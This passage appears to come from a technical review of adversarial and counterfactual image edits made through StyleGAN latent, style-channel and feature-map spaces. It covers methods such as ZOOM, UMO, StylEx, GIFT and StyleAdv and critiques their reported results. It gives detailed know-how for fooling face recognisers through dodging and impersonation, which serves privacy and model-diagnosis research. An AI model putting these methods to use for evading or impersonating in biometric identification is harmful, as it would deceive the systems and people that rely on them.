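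When ImU had access to the victim classifier's gradients, its success rate was close to 100% on all six face classifiers tested. Those tests used 12 people, and the targets for each person were the 20 identities that the classifier scored as most similar to that person before the attack. Success averaged about 90% over the most similar fifth of all identities but only 44% over all of them. ImU's edits looked more natural than those of a pixel attack confined to the area of a pair of spectacles, but the pixel attack had a higher success rate over all identities, at 51%.

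An and colleagues' attack succeeded 93.75% of the time both with and without their pose-matching step. A common direction therefore existed even among photographs inverted in the ordinary way, which contradicts the stronger version of their argument. Pose matching did improve the pictures. Removing it worsened the quality score from 49.2 to 59.1, more than the 7 points lost by using the squared penalty.

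## Selecting and perturbing individual style channels

Changing one number in a W+ code alters the styles of a whole layer, so hair, lighting and expression may shift together. In style space, an attacker can rescale one feature channel and leave the other 9,087 style values alone. The attacker can then often name the change that fooled the classifier, and avoid channels that would alter the sitter. But the attacker has to choose the channels, and the photograph needs a style code that still responds normally when a channel is changed.

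### How cleanly one channel controls one feature

Wu and colleagues compared the latent spaces on three scores, each with a maximum of 1. Disentanglement is high when each dimension captures at most one attribute, and completeness is high when at most one dimension controls each attribute. Informativeness measures how accurately a simple model can predict the attributes from the latent code.

They generated 500,000 faces and labelled them with 40 classifiers for attributes such as grey hair and lipstick. Thirty-one of these attributes were common enough to use. For each one, they kept only the 2% of faces with the strongest positive scores and the 2% with the strongest negative scores.

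| Image set | Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary samples | Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary samples | W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Ordinary samples | S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Mixed codes | W+ | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Mixed codes | S | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

Comparing S with W+ required a separate set of images, because ordinary sampling gives every layer the same code. Wu and colleagues made each W+ code by joining 18 random W codes. The resulting faces looked somewhat less natural, and only 25 attributes were common enough to use. On these images, S scored 0.09 higher than W+ on disentanglement, compared with 0.21 higher than W on ordinarily sampled images.

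An attacker who starts from a photograph often has a W+ code, so the smaller lead may be more relevant. However, 18 unrelated codes differ from each other much more than the layer codes most encoders produce, and e4e in particular keeps its layer codes nearly identical.

### Finding channels by region, example or text

To find channels that affect only one part of a face, Wu and colleagues differentiated the generated image with respect to each channel. This gives a gradient map, which is large wherever the picture responds to that channel. They computed the maps at 32×32 positions and compared them with a segmentation network's outlines of the hair, mouth and other regions. For each region they kept the strongest part of the map, cut to the same area as the region, and computed

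overlap = |map ∩ region| / |region|²

The square favours small regions, where a close match is less likely to be a coincidence. They repeated this for 1,000 faces. A channel counted as local if one region had the highest overlap in most of the images and no other region had it more than half as often.

Of the 6,048 channels that act on feature maps, 1,871 (31%) passed, most of them in the middle layers. Of those that passed, 35% were clothing channels and 21% were hair channels. The clothing channels would be of little use against a recogniser that receives only the cropped face. A smaller share of channels passed in other generators, at 15% for cars and 8% for bedrooms, so faces are again the easiest subject.

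A second method finds the channels for a named attribute from 10 to 30 example images. For each example, Wu and colleagues subtract the average style vector of all generated images and divide each channel by its standard deviation σ. If μ_u and σ_u are the mean and standard deviation of these normalised differences for channel u over the examples, its relevance is

θ_u = |μ_u| / σ_u

A channel scores highly if its value is unusual in the same way in nearly every example. A search using 1,000 examples per attribute, with the top 30 channels checked by eye, found single-channel controls for 16 of 26 attributes. For 14 of those 16, the top-ranked channel was correct. Tests on three attributes used only 20 examples and limited the search to channels local to the right region. In those tests, a correct channel ranked among the top five more than 92% of the time.

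The other ten attributes, including youth, had no clean single-channel control. Wrinkles, grey hair and glasses each had their own channels, so an attack on an age classifier may need to combine several. One channel controlled apparent gender. An attacker testing a gender classifier would have to exclude it, because moving it far enough changes the correct label.

Patashnik, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *StyleCLIP*, replaced the example images with a text description. Their method relies on CLIP, which places pictures and text in one embedding space:

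1. Embed a description of the target, such as "a sports car", and a neutral one, such as "a car". Average each over a bank of sentence templates and subtract to get a text direction Δt.
2. For each style channel c, generate 100 pairs of images that differ only in that channel, set five standard deviations below and above its starting value. The difference between the two embeddings is Δi_c.
3. Compute the channel's relevance as the average of Δi_c · Δt. This assumes that a change described in words points in roughly the same direction as the same change in a picture.
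4. Set every channel whose relevance is smaller in size than a threshold β to zero, and use the remaining values as the edit direction.

The second step takes about four hours but runs only once per generator, after which each edit takes 72 milliseconds. For the prompt "grey hair", a high threshold β changed only the hair colour, while a lower one also added wrinkles and altered the shape of the face. A low threshold gives an attacker more ways to change the classifier's score, but makes it harder to tell which feature caused the change.

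Many channels do nearly the same thing. Simsar, Kocasari and colleagues (2022), in *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them*, note that over 300 control hair. They group channels whose edits change similar parts of the picture, and value each channel by the average LPIPS change it causes. They then select channels one by one with a rule that gives less credit for a second choice from the same group. For example, if a group already contains a selected channel with a value of 5, another with a value of 4 adds log(10/6), or 0.51, while a channel with a value of 3 from a new group adds log 4, or 1.39. This method would suit an attacker who wants to test many different weaknesses. For a single photograph, LPIPS would be more useful as a penalty, so that the attacker prefers channels that lower the margin a lot and change the picture little.

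### One large change or several small ones

None of these selection methods uses the victim model. With access to its gradients, an attacker can estimate how much a change of one standard deviation (σ) in each channel would lower the margin, by multiplying the margin's gradient for that channel by the channel's σ. As in ImU, scaling by σ accounts for channels whose values vary on different scales. A gradient of 0.05 on a channel with a σ of 16 gives 0.8 per deviation, while a gradient of 0.5 on a channel with a σ of 0.2 gives 0.1.

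Suppose that the margin is 1.2 and that three channels lower it by 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 per standard deviation. The best edit depends on how the attacker measures its size:

| Edit | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Sum of changes | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First channel only | 1.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| No channel moves more than 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.73 |
| Shortest Euclidean change | 1.30 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 1.95 | 1.39 |

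Each of these edits brings the margin to zero, so any further movement changes the predicted class. Using the first channel alone requires moving it by 1.2/0.8, or 1.5 deviations. If no channel may move by more than one deviation, the attacker must move all three by the full deviation. With a bound of 1.1 deviations, the first two channels would be enough, because together they would lower the margin by 1.21.

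Penalising the sum of the changes tends to concentrate the edit in a single channel, while limiting the change in each channel tends to spread it across many. A single-channel edit is the easiest to explain, but changing face width by 1.5 standard deviations may look much worse than changing face width, hair colour and lighting by one standard deviation each.

The arithmetic also assumes that the effects are additive. Demodulation undermines this assumption because raising one style value weakens the other channels in the same layer. A gradient measured at the starting code may also be inaccurate 1.5 deviations away. An attacker should therefore recompute the margin after each change.

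An edit can also combine many channels and still leave chosen features alone. To edit only the mouth, for example, *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) projects the classifier's gradient onto latent directions that change the mouth but not the rest of the picture. It finds these directions using J, the matrix of derivatives of a region's pixels with respect to the latent code. A small step n changes the region by about nᵀJᵀJn, so eigenvectors of JᵀJ with large eigenvalues change the region, and those with eigenvalues near zero hardly affect it.

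The same calculation can hold facial landmarks or a face recogniser's embedding fixed instead of pixels. Fixing the embedding would suit an attack on an age classifier, which should leave the sitter recognisable, but it would rule out most of the change that a dodging attack needs. One way to compute JᵀJ takes one backward pass per latent dimension, or 512 passes in W and 9,088 in S. The result holds only near the code where J was measured.

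### ZOOM: a search over named attributes

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, combined text directions with an adversarial search. Their tool, ZOOM, tests which visual attributes can make a classifier change its answer, without needing a labelled test set. The user supplies a list such as bangs, pale skin and bushy eyebrows, and StyleCLIP's relevance measurements turn each item into a direction Δs_i in style space. ZOOM cuts the channels whose values fall below a threshold and scales each direction to length 1. The attacked image is then

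x_adv = G(s + Σ_i a_i · Δs_i / ‖Δs_i‖)

where s is the starting style code and the a_i are the edit weights, one for each attribute. A negative weight removes an attribute. The search changes only these weights, so an edit with five attributes has just five free numbers. It minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- The target loss pushes the classifier towards the opposite of its original answer.
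- The structure loss uses SSIM to keep the image's contrast, background and shapes close to the original.
- The attribute loss penalises a change in CLIP's own classification of the image. If the victim detects glasses, for example, this loss discourages simply adding or removing glasses.

After each gradient step, ZOOM clamps every weight to the range from −ε to ε, since exaggerated edits make the image collapse. Luo and colleagues used an ε of 30 and a step size of 0.2.

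The tests covered classifiers for perceived age and big lips, starting from bangs, blond hair, bushy eyebrows, pale skin and a pointy nose. The table shows the percentage of edited images on which the classifier's output flipped. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Search | Age classifier | Big-lips classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Five initial attributes | 61.95 | 83.47 |
| Beard added | 72.08 | 90.07 |
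| Smiling added | 87.47 | 96.27 |
| Lipstick added | 90.96 | 94.07 |
| 200 iterations | 92.91 | 94.87 |

Part of the increase probably comes from letting the style code move farther. The clamp limits each weight separately, so if the directions were orthogonal, five attributes could move the code by up to 30√5, or about 67, and eight by up to 30√8, or about 85. Showing that smiling itself affects the age classifier would require holding the total distance fixed.

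Adding lipstick to the edited attributes lowered the flip rate for big lips by 2.2 points. The earlier edits were still available with lipstick's weight set to zero, so the new attribute did not make flipping harder. The search may have failed to find those edits, or it may have lowered the total loss by trading some flips for a closer likeness.

The update rule affects both how often the attack changes the classifier's prediction and how closely the edited image resembles the original. In a separate test on the age classifier, ordinary gradient steps flipped the prediction for 67% of images with an average SSIM of 0.57, while sign steps flipped 50% with an SSIM of 0.81. Luo and colleagues saw the sign version oscillate around poor solutions, because it can only visit points on a grid. But its images stayed much closer to the originals, so we can't tell from this comparison which rule flips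 more images at the same SSIM.

ZOOM also ranks attributes by how much the classifier's output changes, on average, when the search can edit only that attribute. To check the ranking, Luo and colleagues trained an age classifier on images of 10,000 young people with bangs and 10,000 older people without them, but only 100 images each of young people without bangs and older people with them. ZOOM correctly ranked bangs highest. But it can only find weaknesses involving attributes that the user thought to list.

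### Searching without a list

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis*, removed that limit. Their tool, UMO, searches for a style edit Δs directly and names it afterwards. It minimises

L(Δs) = L_target + 10 · L_CLIP + 100 · L_SSIM + ‖Δs‖₁

The first three terms serve the same purposes as ZOOM's. The last term sums the absolute changes in all the style values, which favours edits that change few channels, as in the three-channel example.

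Like ImU, UMO searches for edits that work on many images. It keeps several edit vectors, tries all of them on each new image and updates only the most effective one, so different vectors can specialise in different weaknesses. In one run on a gender classifier, one vector came to add smiles and another to remove them. UMO then compares the edited and original images in CLIP's embedding space and matches the difference to a list of attributes written by GPT-4, a language model.

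Wang and colleagues tested UMO on classifiers with planted biases. It ranked smiling first for a gender classifier trained mostly on smiling men and unsmiling women, and lipstick first for a biased glasses classifier. For an age classifier biased towards bangs, it ranked brown hair first and bangs second. Ranking brown hair first may not be a mistake, because 86% of the brown-haired faces in CelebA, the celebrity portraits used for training, are labeled "young".

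Such correlations also arise without being planted. Wu and colleagues observed that a lipstick classifier may fail to detect lipstick on a man because few men in its training data wore it. Changing a single channel to make a face look more masculine could therefore fool this classifier without removing the lipstick.

UMO's freer search also succeeded more often than ZOOM. It changed an ordinary age classifier's prediction on 99% of images after 25 steps and on all of them after 100. In Luo and colleagues' tests of a similar classifier, ZOOM with eight attributes did so on 80% and 91% of images, respectively. Neither paper reports how far these particular edits moved the images from the originals, so UMO's higher success rates may partly reflect larger changes.

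### Starting from a photograph

ZOOM and UMO sampled their starting images from the generator. Wang and colleagues mention that s could come from an inverted photograph, but they chose generated images to explore a wider range of faces.

The usual trade-off between accurate reconstruction and editability is most severe in style space, S. When Wu and colleagues optimised codes for real photographs, S gave the closest reconstructions, followed by W+ and then W. The order reversed for editing, with the same edits producing obvious artefacts on codes in S and the most natural pictures on codes in W. A channel that cleanly controls smiling on generated faces may therefore do something else on a photograph if optimisation has pushed the style values into unusual combinations.

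Wu and colleagues trained an encoder that outputs style values, using LPIPS on real portraits reduced to 128×128 pixels. Its reconstructions resembled the photographs but had compression artefacts. Another 50 steps of optimisation in S, instead of the usual few thousand, removed these and left a code that could still be edited cleanly. They show the results in pictures but give no reconstruction scores, so the method is hard to compare with later feature-map encoders. StyleCLIP instead uses e4e and adds its channel edits to the styles computed from the W+ code, which should make the edits more reliable but loses more of the sitter's identity.

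A version of ZOOM for photographs would need the usual precautions against inversion error. The structure and attribute losses should use the photograph x in place of G(s), and the classifier should assign x and G(s) the same label before the search begins. The photographs would also need correct labels, because ZOOM reverses the classifier's initial prediction even when it is wrong. The age classifier was 86% accurate on CelebA, so if it did about as well on generated faces, roughly one image in seven was misclassified at the start, and a successful flip would correct the error. These images are easy to discard when the true labels are known.

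Local channels also seem well suited to the method Khine and colleagues used, which adds only the difference between two generated images to the photograph. If an edit changes only the hair, that difference is close to zero elsewhere, so the face and background would stay almost unchanged. The hair could still show a mismatch if the inversion had changed its outline.

### StylEx: training the generator around the victim

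An ordinary StyleGAN learns to make convincing images, and it may ignore a detail that the victim depends on. *Explaining in Style* (2021) describes StylEx, a system that trains a generator, discriminator and encoder together for one particular classifier C. The encoder turns a photograph x into a code E(x). StylEx joins this code to the classifier's output C(x), converts the result to style values and generates a reconstruction. Besides the usual GAN losses, training minimises

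‖x_rec − x‖₁ + LPIPS(x_rec, x) + ‖E(x_rec) − E(x)‖₁ + D_KL[ C(x_rec) ‖ C(x) ]

where D_KL measures the difference between the classifier's probabilities for the two images. The last term penalises a reconstruction that changes the classifier's answer. It therefore trains directly against the inversion failures that can inflate an attack's success rate, although the paper doesn't report how often the answer still changes. Giving the generator C(x) as an input also makes the style channels depend on the classifier's decision.

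A procedure called AttFind then looks for the channels that most affect the classifier. It raises and lowers each channel on a set of images and records the average change in the classifier's score for a chosen class. It selects the channel with the largest effect, sets aside the images on which that channel had a large enough effect, and repeats the process for the rest. For a single photograph, a greedy version adds channels one at a time until the classifier's decision changes.

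The next table gives the percentage of 1,000 images whose classification flipped after edits to at most ten channels. The first column shows results for Wu and colleagues' example-based selection on an ordinary StyleGAN2, the second for AttFind on a generator trained without the classifier, and the third for the full StylEx.

| Classifier | Example-based selection | AttFind, no classifier in training | StylEx |
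|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6 | 58.2 | 91.2 |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8 | 18.9 | 66.7 |
| Cat or dog | 1.0 | 15.7 | 25.0 |
| Apparent age | 16.9 | 93.0 | 93.9 |
| Apparent gender | 14.3 | 82.7 | 83.2 |

On faces, nearly all of the gain came from selecting channels by their effect on the victim classifier. Training the generator with the classifier added less than one point on faces, but it made a much larger difference for leaves and retinas, where the classes depend on small details. When trained without the classifier, the retina generator produced only healthy eyes, so no edit could show the disease.

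Training StylEx requires the victim's gradients, but AttFind requires only the victim's scores. AttFind uses many queries, since testing 6,048 channels in both directions takes 12,096 per image. An attacker could reduce this number by searching on a few images and reusing the best channels on others, or by ranking all the channels with a single gradient if one is available.

These flip rates are not attack success rates. The channels that StylEx found for the leaf and retina classifiers matched known signs of disease, so an edit that removes those signs may well have produced a picture of a healthy leaf or eye, in which case the classifier's new label would be correct.

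### When an edit changes the true label

A counterfactual explanation shows how an image would have to differ for the classifier's output to change. A smile detector is correct if its output changes to "not smiling" after an edit removes the smile from a portrait. An edit that causes the same "not smiling" output by changing the hair colour, with the smile still there, is adversarial. The same search, with the same loss and starting code, can produce either edit.

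Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, make this connection explicit. They invert CelebA photographs into StyleGAN3, a later version of the generator, and follow the classifier's gradient in latent space until its score passes a target. They call this space StyleSpace but give it 512 dimensions, which fits W better than S. Their loss has no distance penalty and no term to preserve the true label. In their examples for a smile classifier, smiles appear or disappear, sometimes subtly, so the edits explain the classifier rather than fool it.

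They argue that moving along the range of natural images avoids the imperceptible noise of pixel attacks, as long as the latent space represents those images well. It did not represent some photographs well. In three reconstructions they show, inversion had already changed the sitter's profile, eyes or hair before the search began. An explanation based on such a reconstruction could mistakenly attribute those changes to the classifier.

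Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, object that a natural-looking edit can still be an adversarial example. A classifier's output has small irregularities even among realistic images, and searching for the smallest edit that crosses the decision boundary tends to exploit them. If a face is already close to the boundary between smiling and serious, a faint mixture of unrelated changes may flip the classification. Bender and colleagues would prefer a clear change to the mouth, even if it is larger, because it shows what the classifier generally responds to.

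They therefore train a smoother copy of the classifier, follow the copy's gradients, and stop when the original classifier's prediction changes. An attacker doesn't need the smoother copy, since an edit that exploits an irregularity in the original classifier still fools it. The copy might help in a transfer attack, because another model is unlikely to have exactly the same irregularities.

*Looking in the Mirror* (2025) reports a similar pattern on small images of digits and clothes. The first edit to change the classifier's prediction often looked like an adversarial example, and editing further past the decision boundary made the image look more like the target class. An attacker who keeps editing to raise the classifier's confidence may therefore turn an adversarial edit into a counterfactual one.

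The two categories can overlap, depending on the definition. Bender and colleagues give the example of a classifier that changes its answer from "blond" to "non-blond" when a man gains a beard. His hair is still blond, so the edit is adversarial under a definition based on true labels. But if the classifier responds to beards in general, the edit also explains its behaviour well. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) separates the two by the size of the change and reserves "adversarial" for imperceptible ones. That would exclude most style edits, which are meant to be visible.

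ZOOM and UMO use CLIP to keep the true label fixed. When Wang and colleagues removed the CLIP loss from an attack on a gender classifier, the search changed the person's apparent gender. The loss helps, but CLIP is also a neural network and the search follows its gradients, so an edit could change the label a person would give the image without changing CLIP's prediction.

ZOOM relies on its edits leaving an image's correct label unchanged. Luo and colleagues tested this by asking 34 people whether the edited images still had the same label as the originals. The two groups of participants said yes 94% and 91% of the time for human faces, and 90% and 88% of the time for cats and dogs, so roughly a tenth of the judgements were that the label had changed.

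## Attacks through feature maps and reconstruction residuals

Unlike a style value, which scales a whole channel, a feature map lets an attacker alter one eye and leave the other alone.

The gradient shows how much this can help. Let F_c(p) be the activation of channel c at position p, and γ_c(p) the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to that activation. Scaling the whole channel by 1 + δ changes the loss by about

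δ · Σ_p F_c(p) · γ_c(p)

Suppose a channel has an activation of 1 at two positions, and the gradient of the loss is 0.5 at one and −0.5 at the other. Scaling the channel doesn't reduce the loss, because the two effects cancel. Lowering the first activation and raising the second reduces the loss by about 0.71 per unit of Euclidean distance. A 16×16 map with 512 channels has 131,072 values to adjust this way, about 14 times as many as W+.

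### Restoring the detail that a style code loses

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *High-Fidelity GAN Inversion for Image Attribute Editing*, treat inversion as lossy compression. A short code keeps the patterns that many training images share and loses what is particular to one photograph, such as its background, make-up or shadows. Their encoder, HFGI, starts from e4e's reconstruction and computes the residual, x − x_rec. A second network turns the residual into feature maps, and several early generator layers then compute

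F_next = g · Conv(F, w) + h

where Conv is the usual styled convolution. Both g and h come from the residual and have a value at each position, so g can suppress features that the code got wrong and h can add the missing detail.

On 1,500 portraits, HFGI lowered LPIPS to 0.127, from 0.221 for e4e. PTI scored 0.132 in the same test but took 283 seconds per image, compared with 0.24 seconds for HFGI. In a later comparison by Bobkov and colleagues, PTI scored better than HFGI, with 0.085 against 0.117, but HFGI improved on e4e by about as much as in the first test.

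A residual no longer lines up with the image once an edit moves the face. HFGI includes a network that realigns the residual, and edits made without that network showed obvious artefacts. Realignment can still fail when the viewpoint changes a lot. An attacker can avoid the misalignment by changing only the residual and keeping the style code fixed.

*GAN Inversion for Out-of-Range Images with Geometric Transformations* (Kang, Kim and Cho, 2021) replaces the early layers' codes with a feature map and keeps W+ codes for the later layers. The method is meant to invert faces that are not in the standard position, because shifting a feature map shifts the picture. On 50 aligned portraits, a 16×16 map reached a PSNR of 26.5 decibels, compared with 25.6 for optimisation in W+. When each face was moved by 150 pixels, the feature map scored 26.4 and W+ scored 23.9. A feature map helps only if it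 is large enough, since an 8×8 map scored 23.7 on the aligned portraits, below W+.

Changing the age worked with both sizes of feature map, but turning the head worked only with the 8×8 map, because the 16×16 map replaces more of the codes that control pose. The optimiser could also find maps that reproduced the photograph but failed when edited. To prevent this, Kang and colleagues penalised the map's squared distance from an encoder's prediction and clipped unusual values in the remaining codes.

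### GIFT: an adversarial search in feature space

GIFT is the privacy tool that Li and colleagues built on this kind of inversion. It tries to make face recognisers match the portrait to a chosen other person, and it works as follows:

1. Invert the photograph. The encoder from Kang and colleagues predicts a starting point in F, and 1,200 optimisation steps refine it by minimising ‖x − G(w)‖² + 10 · ‖φ(x) − φ(G(w))‖², where φ is the LPIPS network.
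2. Generate the current image and, with a preset probability, resize it or add noise. Pass the result to N surrogate recognisers and compute L_adv = (1/N) · Σ_n [1 − cos(f_n(T(G(w))), f_n(x_t))]. T is the random change and x_t is a photograph of the target.
3. Divide the photograph and the current image into regions such as the nose, mouth and hair, using a segmentation network. L_sem is the cross-entropy between the two maps.
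4. Update w to reduce L_adv + 0.01 · L_sem, and return to step 2. The search stops after 50 updates.

The segmentation term penalises changes to the position or outline of the nose, for example, but shading, skin texture and eye colour can change freely inside each region. Li and colleagues chose it over a squared pixel error because they expected the pixel error to cause artefacts and weaken the attack. Without any such term, the person's apparent identity changed.

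The search has no penalty for perceptual or latent distance, so much of the limit on the edit comes from the small number of updates. The optimiser, Adam, usually moves each number by no more than the learning rate per step. At GIFT's learning rate of 0.002, 50 steps can change each number by up to about 0.1.

GIFT's inversion loss also omits both restraints that Kang and colleagues added. In their tests, codes found without those restraints reconstructed the photograph well but gave poor edits. GIFT therefore probably starts from codes that would also give poor edits, yet its attack still succeeds. This is further evidence that an adversarial search does not need the kind of editability required to add a smile or change a hairstyle.

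The table gives the percentage of portraits that each recogniser accepted as the target, with its threshold set at a false match rate of 0.01. The surrogates did not include the recogniser under test. LADN is a set of 332 portraits.

| Victim | GIFT, CelebA-HQ | CLIP2Protect, CelebA-HQ | GIFT, LADN | CLIP2Protect, LADN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 95.70 | 81.10 | 94.61 | 91.57 |
| IR152 | 92.50 | 48.42 | 98.20 | 53.31 |
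| FaceNet | 63.50 | 41.72 | 85.03 | 47.91 |
| MobileFace | 91.90 | 75.26 | 96.41 | 79.94 |

GIFT averaged 89.73% and CLIP2Protect 64.90%, but the gain varied widely. It was 3 points for IRSE50 on LADN and about 45 for IR152. In identification, GIFT made the target the top match for 57.1% of portraits and CLIP2Protect for 18.2%. Inversion error is unlikely to explain these results, because losing the original identity does little to help impersonation.

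Unlike CLIP2Protect, GIFT uses F instead of W+, searches all the layers, does not tune the generator, and does not have to produce make-up that fits a text prompt. Two further experiments by Li and colleagues isolate the effects of some of these differences.

One paper compared a search of all layers with a search restricted to the later layers that control make-up. It made each attack against a single recogniser and tested it on three others, at false acceptance rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The attacks found by searching all layers transferred much better. We should expect some advantage, because the wider search includes every edit available to the narrower one and can also change face shape. Changes to face shape are the most likely to make the sitter look like someone else, so a fairer test would compare the two searches at the same level of visible change.

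The other experiment compared latent spaces. Mean FID over the four recognisers was 42.14 for W, 39.97 for W+ and 31.26 for F. Attacks in W transferred best but produced the worst images by this measure. Attacks in F transferred nearly as well and produced the best images. Li and colleagues write that W+ produced lower-quality images than W, but W+ had the better FID.

W transferred best even though it gives the attacker the fewest numbers to adjust. A likely reason is that a change in W affects all layers together, which makes it hard to exploit a quirk of one surrogate. A feature map has enough freedom to fit such quirks, which the victim may not share.

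The three spaces rank the same by FID as they usually do by reconstruction accuracy. For F, FID also hardly varied with the recogniser under test, ranging from 31.12 to 31.42. Most of the difference between spaces therefore probably comes from inversion, and the scores are weak evidence of whether an edit in F looks more natural than one in W. In the pictures that Li and colleagues show, GIFT preserved backgrounds better than CLIP2Protect, as one would expect from a feature map.

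### StyleAdv: editing the code or the residual

StyleAdv offers two attacks that begin with the same e4e inversion. The latent attack changes the W+ code, using the loss given at the start. In its unguided form, the search can go in any direction. It converges quickly, but Le and Carlsson found that it sometimes altered facial features enough to weaken the resemblance. The guided form starts from a second code, w_tgt, which has an attribute such as a beard, and searches for a blend

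w = α ⊙ w0 + (1 − α) ⊙ w_tgt

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The optimiser chooses a separate α for each number in the code. This gave more control over the result and kept the sitter more recognisable.

The residual attack leaves w0 fixed:

1. Compute the residual R = x − x_rec.
2. Pass R through a second encoder, which outputs a scale s and a shift t. Each has 512 channels at 64×64 positions.
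3. At the generator's 64×64 layer, replace the features f with f · (1 + s) + t. With the original R, this restores detail to the reconstruction.
4. Change R by gradient descent to push the face away from the sitter's identity, with penalties on perceptual distance and on the squared change in R.

After the first update, the residual R is an input that the attacker can set freely, and it no longer records what inversion missed. The encoder's first layer works at 256×256 pixels, so R has about 197,000 values, 21 times as many as a W+ code. The face stays in the position set by w0, so the attack does not need HFGI's realignment step.

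Le and Carlsson tested both attacks on face verification with LFW. The last column of the table is a recalculation, explained below.

| Victim | Latent attack, % | Residual attack, % | Residual attack, matching pairs only, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (irse50) | 94.25 | 99.77 | 99.53 |
| ArcFace (ir152) | 96.87 | 99.63 | 99.27 |
| FaceNet | 96.51 | 95.30 | 90.60 |
| CurricularFace | 98.44 | 100 | 100 |
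| MobileFaceNet | 99.76 | 100 | 100 |

The residual attack did better against every recogniser except FaceNet. On a second dataset, MS-Celeb-1M, it did better against all five, though only narrowly against FaceNet (94.9% to 94.2%).

The LFW benchmark has 3,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people. An attack that hides identity can succeed only on the matching pairs, because the system should reject the others anyway. But the published confusion matrices show that the residual attack's success rates count all 6,000 pairs. FaceNet rejected 2,718 matching pairs and 3,000 non-matching ones, which gives the published rate of 95.30% (5,718/6,000). On the matching pairs alone, the attack succeeded 90.6% of the time.

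There are no matrices for the latent attack, so it is unclear whether its success rates include non-matching pairs. If they do, its success on matching pairs was 88.5% for irse50 and 93.0% for FaceNet, and the residual attack's lead on irse50 would be 11 points instead of 5.5. If they include only matching pairs, the latent attack's lead on FaceNet would grow from 1.2 points to 5.9. In both cases, the residual attack does better on irse50 and the latent attack does better on FaceNet.

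Inversion error probably accounts for much of the latent attack's success. StyleAdv's stopping thresholds for these recognisers were between 0.36 and 0.43. Yan and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.51 between photographs and their e4e reconstructions. If StyleAdv measures cosine distance, that similarity is equivalent to a distance of 0.49, which exceeds all five thresholds. The latent attack's average distance on irse50 was 0.48, about what inversion alone might produce.

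StyleAdv's published procedure makes this more likely, because it first queries the victim with the unedited reconstruction. If that image passes the threshold, the search ends after one update. The residual attack starts from a reconstruction with its detail restored, so less of its success should come from lost identity. Running both unedited starting images through the recognisers would measure the difference.

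These rates also aren't comparable with GIFT's 89.73%, because StyleAdv's are for dodging with a few queries to the victim model, while GIFT's is for impersonation with no queries. When StyleAdv aimed at a target identity, using irse50 as the surrogate, it prevented FaceNet from recognizing the original person in 84% of cases and ir152 in all cases, but it succeeded at impersonation much less often.

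### StyleAdv's image-quality scores

Le and Carlsson report an LPIPS of 0.2665 for the latent attack and 0.1864 for the residual attack. Their table marks every measure with an upward arrow, which normally means that higher is better. However, they write that lower scores mean less distortion, which is correct for LPIPS. The residual attack therefore changed the image less, even though it usually fooled the recognisers more often.

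The table lists MS-SSIM scores of 0.1368 for the residual attack and 0.2284 for the latent attack. MS-SSIM is a version of SSIM that compares images at several scales. Higher scores are normally better, but the text again treats lower as better. The published numbers are probably 1 minus the usual score, which would make the usual scores about 0.86 and 0.77. If they were ordinary MS-SSIM scores, both attacks would have destroyed most of the picture's structure, and the residual attack would have done more damage.

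The same table's scores for Fawkes, an older tool that hides small changes in a portrait's pixels, are weak evidence that StyleAdv preserves images better. Fawkes has a mean squared error of 0.4456. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that would be a typical change of 0.67 per value, far too large for a tool of this kind. If they run from −1 to 1, it would still be a third of the full range. The scores for Fawkes may therefore come from a different scale or contain an error.

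LPIPS also failed to detect the small artefacts that Le and Carlsson sometimes saw when they looked closely at images from the residual attack. They considered the guided latent attack more reliable in appearance.

### Whether the edits are semantic

A semantic edit is one that a person could describe, such as a wider nose or darker hair. An attacker who edits a feature map or residual can change the image at thousands of separate positions, and the resulting pattern need not correspond to any facial attribute. Papers on StyleGAN attacks often assume that anything the generator produces is semantic, which is reasonable for small changes in W but less so for these edits.

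Le and Carlsson describe residual editing as adding "invisible noise", and their transfer results support that description. They made attacks with each of five recognisers, tested the attacks on all five, and divided each distance by the victim recogniser's threshold, so a value above 1 means success. The table shows averages of their rounded results.

| Attack | Tested on the recogniser used to make it | Tested on the other four |
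|---|---|---|
| Latent, guided | 1.14 | 1.24 |
| Residual | 1.50 | 1.23 |

The residual attack is clearly stronger only against the recogniser whose gradients it followed. These averages show no difference in transfer between it and the latent attack, although Le and Carlsson conclude that the residual attack transfers better. If the residual attack mostly changed the shape of the face, its advantage should carry over to other recognisers. An advantage limited to one model suggests that the attack exploits that model's peculiarities, as pixel noise often does. The stopping rule may also have affected the distances, so this evidence is not conclusive.

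Bobkov and colleagues' encoder also uses a 64×64 map, and when they removed the network that adapts the map to each edit, ordinary edits stopped working. Reconstruction improved slightly, with LPIPS falling from 0.019 to 0.016, but FID after ageing the face worsened from 41.7 to 54.6. An attack that works well through features at this resolution therefore probably doesn't rely on the generator's ordinary controls for age or expression.

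Latent edits aren't necessarily semantic either. Guiding the edit towards purple hair was among the more effective of StyleAdv's text-based edits, and worked better than guiding it towards an angry or surprised face, even though hair colour should matter little to a face recogniser. Because each number in the code has its own α, the optimiser can pick out whichever parts of the purple-haired code mislead the recogniser, and those parts may have little to do with hair.

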